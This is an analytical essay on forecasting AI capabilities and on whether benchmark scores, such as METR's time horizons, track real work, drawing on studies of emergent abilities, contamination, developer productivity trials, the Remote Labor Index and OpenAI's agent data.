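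In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside such models. They used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. In a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the right token stayed near zero, then rose sharply at a different point in each run. Parts of the network learned which earlier tokens to draw on at that same point. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version of the same model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. So some jumps are real changes in the model, at least in small models.

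### Predicting a jump in advance

A more sensitive measurement can replace a row of zeros with a trend. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model try each problem again and again, up to 100,000 times, until it succeeded. In this way they could measure success rates of around 1 in 100,000. They found that the success rate P often followed

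P = exp(−c/N^α)

where N is the number of weights and c and α are constants. The law makes −ln P shrink by the same factor every time N grows by the same factor. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one four times larger succeeds once in 100, −ln P has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. The next three fourfold increases should then give success rates of about 10, 32 and 56 per cent. An ordinary test of 100 questions would probably have shown zero for the first model and about 1 for the second, which is not enough for a forecast.

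Before training a model with 2.4 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used smaller models to predict its programming score to within 0.05 per cent. Performance on some other tasks improved faster than their scaling law predicts. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses mask the smaller models' very low success rates.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave weak models extra training on the task. The ability then appeared after less general training, and the more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They extended this trend back to almost no extra examples to estimate when an ordinary model would acquire the ability. On four well-known tests, the estimates were close to the point where the ability actually appeared, in some cases using models with only a quarter of the compute needed to reach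 it. Training compute is growing four- to sixfold a year, so a fourfold gap gives about nine to twelve months' warning.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined results from many developers' models and could often forecast the rise in performance from models that scored only slightly better than guessing.

Chance limits how precisely anyone can forecast a single training run, but signs inside the model can help. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and tracked when each formed a component that attends to the previous token. The time it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned to continue repeated patterns (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically about 15 per cent of the training run in advance. But in an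 artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. Howe had to combine it with other signs to eliminate the false alarms.

All these methods need a test for the ability, and Howe's also requires knowing how the ability works inside the model. They would not have helped anyone in 2016 who hadn't thought to test for programming. They also depend on developers continuing to train models in roughly the same way. Erdil cites the jump in mathematics scores when reasoning models arrived, which no one could have predicted from curves fitted to ordinary models.

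### The brain as proof of what is enough

Erdil's alternative starts from the fact that the human brain can do the tasks in question, so whatever the brain uses must be enough. He lists four things:

- about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run the system, a common estimate for the brain
- about 10²⁴ operations to train it, since a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30
- a training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, because it has to fit in the genome, which takes much less than 10⁴⁵ operations to find
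- as much data as a person takes in while growing up

The figure of 10⁴⁵ is a thermodynamic upper limit on the useful computation evolution could have done. Erdil judged that developers already had the first two items and, for most tasks, the data. (PaLM had used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022.) If AI still couldn't do everything people can, the missing item had to be the algorithm.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to find one. Erdil therefore gives the same chance of success to each tenfold increase between the computation developers had already used and a limit of 10⁴⁵ operations. He estimates that they had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations and expects the total to grow a thousandfold, or three tenfold steps, by the end of the decade. If they had used 10³⁰, there are 15 steps to the limit, so the chance of success by then is 3/15, or 20 per cent. If they had used 10²⁶,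 there are 19 steps and the chance is 16 per cent. He then halves the 20 per cent because the whole approach might be wrong, which gives a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030.

The starting point matters less than the upper limit. The table gives the chance before halving.

| Already spent | Limit 10⁴⁵ | Limit 10⁴⁰ | Limit 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 16% | 21% | 33% |
| 10²⁸ | 18% | 25% | 43% |
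| 10³⁰ | 20% | 30% | 60% |

Erdil has a reason to think that 10⁴⁵ is enough, but no reason to think that anything near it is necessary. Engineers, unlike evolution, can learn from failed experiments. Erdil expects the first human-level systems to make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, so he thinks the true chance is well above 10 per cent, though he doesn't know by how much.

More seriously, the calculation leaves out nearly everything measured along the way. At a steady rate, about one of the three tenfold steps has passed since March 2025. Someone who repeated the calculation now, from 10³¹, would get 2/14, or 14 per cent. The chance has fallen even though AI improved quickly over that period, because the only evidence used is whether the search has finished. The result works better as a starting estimate to combine with measured trends.

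The method doesn't necessarily lead to an early date either. A month later, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work.

Erdil makes a more specific prediction by asking which tasks human brains have the best algorithms for. Evolution had a very long time to refine sight and movement but little time to refine scientific reasoning. This idea is related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. Erdil therefore expected AI to reach human level in science sooner than in physical work. An earlier study had instead treated scientific skill as a sign that a job was safe from language models. The mathematical results of 2026 fit Erdil's prediction well.

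### Kurzweil's forecast

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, combined this with Moore's law, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. That date is still three years away, but it now looks far more plausible than Robin Hanson's estimate of well over a century, which he reached by asking researchers how far their fields had progressed. Kurzweil's prediction has also held up much better than most of his others.

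One forecast is weak evidence, especially when people remember it because it looks accurate. Its date depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold increase takes 6.6 years, so estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000 would spread the date over about 27 years. With Erdil's figure of 10¹⁵, the same method would have wrongly predicted human-level AI around 2022.

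The uncertainty about the brain affects Erdil's calculation less. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, training would take 10²⁶ operations instead of 10²⁴. At fivefold growth a year, developers would have passed the higher level in 2025, about three years after the lower one. Erdil is much less certain about the search for the algorithm, where the possible answers span 15 to 19 powers of ten. Kurzweil's date doesn't account for this search, and the last few years suggest that this was its main omission. Computers fast enough to match many estimates of the brain existed before anyone knew how to make them do all of a person's work.

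### Turning a limit into a requirement

Researchers can use LeCun's formula for compounding errors, which was meant to show that language models are doomed, to calculate how reliable a model has to be. Suppose a month-long software project involves 1,000 decisions and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time, a model must get fewer than about 0.07 per cent of decisions wrong. A model with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would finish fewer than 1 per cent of such projects, so it would almost certainly fail all ten in a test of ten. But researchers can measure its error rate on single decisions today. If that rate halves every four months, the model's successors will reach 0.07 per cent in about eleven months.

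Here the choice of what to measure comes from the argument from first principles, and the date comes from the trend. Either can be wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that errors can make further errors more likely, which would make the requirement stricter.

The requirement may also be unnecessary. Frey and Osborne believed that a creative machine would need explicit rules about what people value, but language models and image generators learned enough of this from examples. Erdil's list is safer because it only describes what would be enough, so a machine that manages with less doesn't contradict it. In the software example, if tests catch nine mistakes out of ten before they do harm, the uncorrected error rate falls to 0.05 per cent, and the model that seemed to be eleven months away would already succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

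## Do rising scores mean better performance at real work?

Anyone who uses test scores to forecast what AI will do at work has to assume that the tests measure the abilities the work needs. Researchers call this construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A written driving test has some construct validity, since people who don't know the rules drive badly, but a learner who memorises the question bank can pass it without being able to park.

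Kwa and colleagues opened their 2025 paper by saying that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, and they proposed the time horizon partly to address this. But a test task that takes a person four hours may still have little in common with four hours of office work.

### Contamination, training and marking

Scores can rise faster than useful ability if models have seen the answers, if developers train them on the kind of task in the test, or if the test covers only tasks that a computer can grade.

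The cleanest way to measure contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this with about 1,200 new problems matched to GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, and models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more. The leading models of the time lost hardly anything, so contamination raised some models' scores but did not explain the leading models' progress.

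Developers can also raise a score without seeing the test questions, by training on similar ones. Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025) pointed out that the year's record time horizons all fell between about one and four hours, a range that included only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's original collection. One more success or failure changes the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. METR publishes the subject of every task, and most tasks of about that length are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. OpenAI had said that it trained its coding models for both.

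Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 per cent of the tasks that took one to two hours, but none of the six that took two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Goel suspects that Anthropic had refrained from training its model to hack. If so, the model's 59-minute horizon partly reflected Anthropic's choice of training material. A competitor could have achieved a longer horizon by training on many cybersecurity problems, without making its model any better at ordinary software work.

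Goel also suspected that METR's formula produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend, because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time and the models' overall scores rise at a steady rate. Another commenter pointed out that small differences in score can therefore mean large differences in horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5 about 70 and o3 about 66, yet Claude's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The plain scores show a gain of nine points from o3 to Claude, which a sceptic could call disappointing for a year of huge investment. Both descriptions are accurate, but the threefold gain is the better one only if longer tasks really do stand for more demanding work.

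Automated tests miss problems they weren't written to check for. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and the maintainers rejected about half, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Their reasons included poor code and breaches of project conventions. At that rate, a model that scores 80 per cent would have about 40 per cent of its repairs accepted. If the share of passing repairs that maintainers accept stays the same, accepted repairs will rise in proportion to the score, but that share could fall if companies train models mainly to pass tests.

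In January 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa explained why it is hard to design tests that don't overestimate real performance. AI companies can train their models on any task that a computer can grade, so test designers have to invent more realistic tasks than the companies do, with far less money.

### Witkin's case against the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, the blogger Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart is almost worthless as evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, because they involve no other people or programs, a single mistake rarely ruins the work, and the surroundings don't change unless the model changes them. METR had itself listed these differences and rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". On the messier half of these tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30 per cent of the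 time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

Witkin also objects to the human testers. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and they made 286 successful attempts at the 97 medium-length tasks, or about three per task. He worries about contamination too. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families in that group. Of those, eleven had published solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions.

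Witkin finds it bizarre that METR paid by the hour in a study of how long people take, but METR also paid bonuses that weaken this criticism. Testers who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the fastest got a further bonus of the full rate times that average. For example, at $75 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, a tester who finished first in three hours would earn $225 + $150 + $300 = $675, while one who finished second in five hours would earn $375 + $150 = $525. With about three testers per task, many had a fair chance of coming first. But testers who had given up on coming first still earned their hourly rate for any extra time, so the scheme probably lengthened some of the times.

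Kwa's list of limitations is a reply to critics in general and doesn't mention Witkin. Kwa concedes that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could favour the models, and that top engineers would be faster than METR's testers. Kwa also acknowledges that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to sort out. Kwa still stands by the slope of the long-run trend.

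Most of Witkin's objections affect the level of the line rather than its slope, and the slope barely changed when ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the human times. On realism, Todd observes that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

Horizons on the graph have grown from a few seconds to many hours, and two- or threefold errors in the human completion times can't produce a change that large. Witkin therefore goes too far when he says that the right amount to learn from the graph is zero because there is too much noise. He said this in the comments on his Transformer article, replying to a reader who said the graph obviously contains some information and asked him for specific predictions. He did grant that the graph would show AI improving at software to anyone who still doubted it.

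Witkin makes a better argument in his reply. METR had found similar trends in other subjects, but he says that companies train aggressively for those tests too, so the agreement is weak confirmation. If companies put more effort into this training each year, the measured trend would be too steep, and neither more testers nor better pay would correct it. Finding out whether this is happening requires looking at work that isn't a test.

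### Two trials with experienced developers

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Those who used AI mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

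This result is compatible with the chart on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour, because the chart measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer to the code. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, tuesdaybornwhale notes that the models' results on METR's own software matched the chart only when METR compared them with contractors, who were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers. For someone who knows the code, a one-hour horizon is therefore equivalent to between 3 and 12 minutes of work. The developers' tasks took about two hours each, far too long for Claude to do reliably alone. The trial also measured whether a person is faster with AI than without it, counting the time spent writing instructions, waiting and checking, which is different from measuring a horizon.

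METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no effect.

METR doesn't trust these estimates much. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so leaving them out makes it look less useful. Timing tasks had also become difficult because developers now ran several agents at once, as METR discussed in its February 2026 progress report. Someone who spends two hours supervising four tasks could truthfully record either two hours or half an hour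 for each. METR thinks the real gain was larger than its estimates. The change among the returning developers, from 19 per cent slower to 18 per cent faster, is in the direction that rising test scores suggest, but its size is uncertain.

### Paid projects and judgement

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can replace a person, whereas a trial of this kind measures how much AI helps one. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, that had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. People compared the AI's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

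On the logistic scale, that is a gain of 3.3 units in just over a year, compared with fewer than two a year for SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam. So the sceptics' claim that test scores rise quickly while performance at real work doesn't improve is wrong for this measure. The size of the gain depends a good deal on one model, though. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21 per cent in Anthropic's table, which is a gain of 2.3 units. The index also leaves out jobs that require back-and-forth with the client, and a client who hired Claude Fable 5.2 would still be dissatisfied more often than not.

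Epoch AI used its own work as a test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Staff marked the output of six recent models by hand, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is a problem for using models to check each other.

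Claude Fable 5.2 still averaged 82 per cent against the employee standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. The number of tasks that fully meet the standard can stay at zero while the marks rise, just as exact-match scoring hid gradual gains in arithmetic, so a count of zero is a poor guide to how close the models are to meeting it. Despite the 17-point gap, the two models are roughly level on the ECI, so someone choosing between them for research work would have learned almost nothing from the index.

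METR's update of the same month included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people at METR's coding and optimisation tasks. They also report improvement on the tasks that are hard to score, so models may still be getting better at judgement even though they are weak at it.

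### Naam's argument from company data

Since September 2026 OpenAI has published how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them, sorted by how long a person would need. Google DeepMind has released a similar chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these figures to calculate the agents' 80 per cent horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time. It is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools in OpenAI's case. Extending METR's chart with the ECI gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's, or nearly nine hours. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark charts imply.

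The claim about growth relies only on OpenAI's data, because Google published data for only one period. OpenAI reports success rates for March and October on tasks that take two to four hours and tasks that take four to eight. As a rough check, we can fit METR's type of curve to the two points for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
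| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At an 80 per cent success rate, the check matches Naam's result on both the level and the slow growth. At 50 per cent, the same four numbers give a doubling time of about five months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have meant 3.9-fold growth over the period, so performance on real work grew more slowly, but not dramatically so.

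The two thresholds give different results because success rose most on the longer tasks, which can lower a fitted 80 per cent horizon, both here and on METR's chart. If October's success on the longer tasks had been 30 per cent instead of 35, the calculated 80 per cent horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16. The calculated figure is not a good measure of progress, because it can more than double when the agents do worse. OpenAI's results on shorter tasks would determine the 80 per cent horizon much better than this calculation can, but Naam's conclusion about growth would be more convincing if it also held at 50 per cent.

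A difference in units explains only part of the 33-fold gap in level. METR measures the time a skilled newcomer would take, whereas the people at OpenAI mostly know the code they are working on. OpenAI's description of its method refers only to the time "a human" would take. If it means a researcher who knows the project, METR's nearly nine hours should be divided by 5 to 18, which gives between half an hour and an hour and three-quarters and would leave a two- to sevenfold gap. Naam allows a factor of ten for this difference, which still leaves a gap of about threefold.

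METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR's tasks have fixed checks, but OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes, and its September figures left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. Those figures also counted tasks in which a researcher had stepped in. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The later figures are for agents working on their own.

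Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. Such changes can also hide improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones. If researchers give it equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 60 per cent. Its successor manages 95 and 45 per cent, so researchers trust it more and make four-fifths of its tasks hard. The overall rate falls to 55 per cent, although the successor is better at both kinds of task. A benchmark avoids this problem because its tasks stay the same.

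A single time horizon for all of this work also hides large differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October they succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks and 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

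### Lagging behind, or a narrower ability?

These results may mean that performance at real work trails test scores but improves at the same rate. Messier tasks, unfamiliar code and higher standards would then delay progress without slowing it. Even Naam's 33-fold gap would be a delay of only five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate, and that delay should stay roughly constant. Or the tests may measure a narrower ability, solving well-specified problems whose answers a computer can check. In that case the gap should keep widening, and models should stay poor at judgement however good they get at code.

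Reinforcement learning could plausibly widen the gap between scores and performance at real work. It needs a reward, and it is hard to reward a model for choosing a good research direction when nobody will know for a year whether it was good. The results on judgement from Epoch AI and METR fit this explanation. The Remote Labor Index and the similar rate of improvement on messier tasks better fit a lag between scores and real work. OpenAI's data fall in between, as performance at real work follows scores at a slower pace, at least at the 50 per cent threshold.

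A few anecdotes also suggest that AI judgement is improving. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited the company's coding agent with key insights, and another said that an idea had worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers in other parts of the company still credited people with all the ideas they named.

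Naam's argument is a forecast from a short trend, not a claim about what machines can do in principle, and it has the usual weaknesses of such forecasts. If the 50 per cent horizon in the table kept growing at the same rate, it would reach a month-long task in the spring of 2029. The 80 per cent horizon, growing at its own rate, would get there in about 2041. Seven months of data can't support either date, and the later one depends on the number that would have more than doubled if the agents had done slightly worse.

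Measures of real work can also turn into ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic now reports the Remote Labor Index when it launches a model, so companies have a reason to train for it. Work that an organisation's own staff mark by hand is harder to train for. If performance at real work is only lagging behind test scores, models should start to meet Epoch AI's standard on some of its tasks within a year or two. But the ECI could rise by another 14 points without models meeting that standard on any of the tasks if the tests measure a narrower ability than real work requires.
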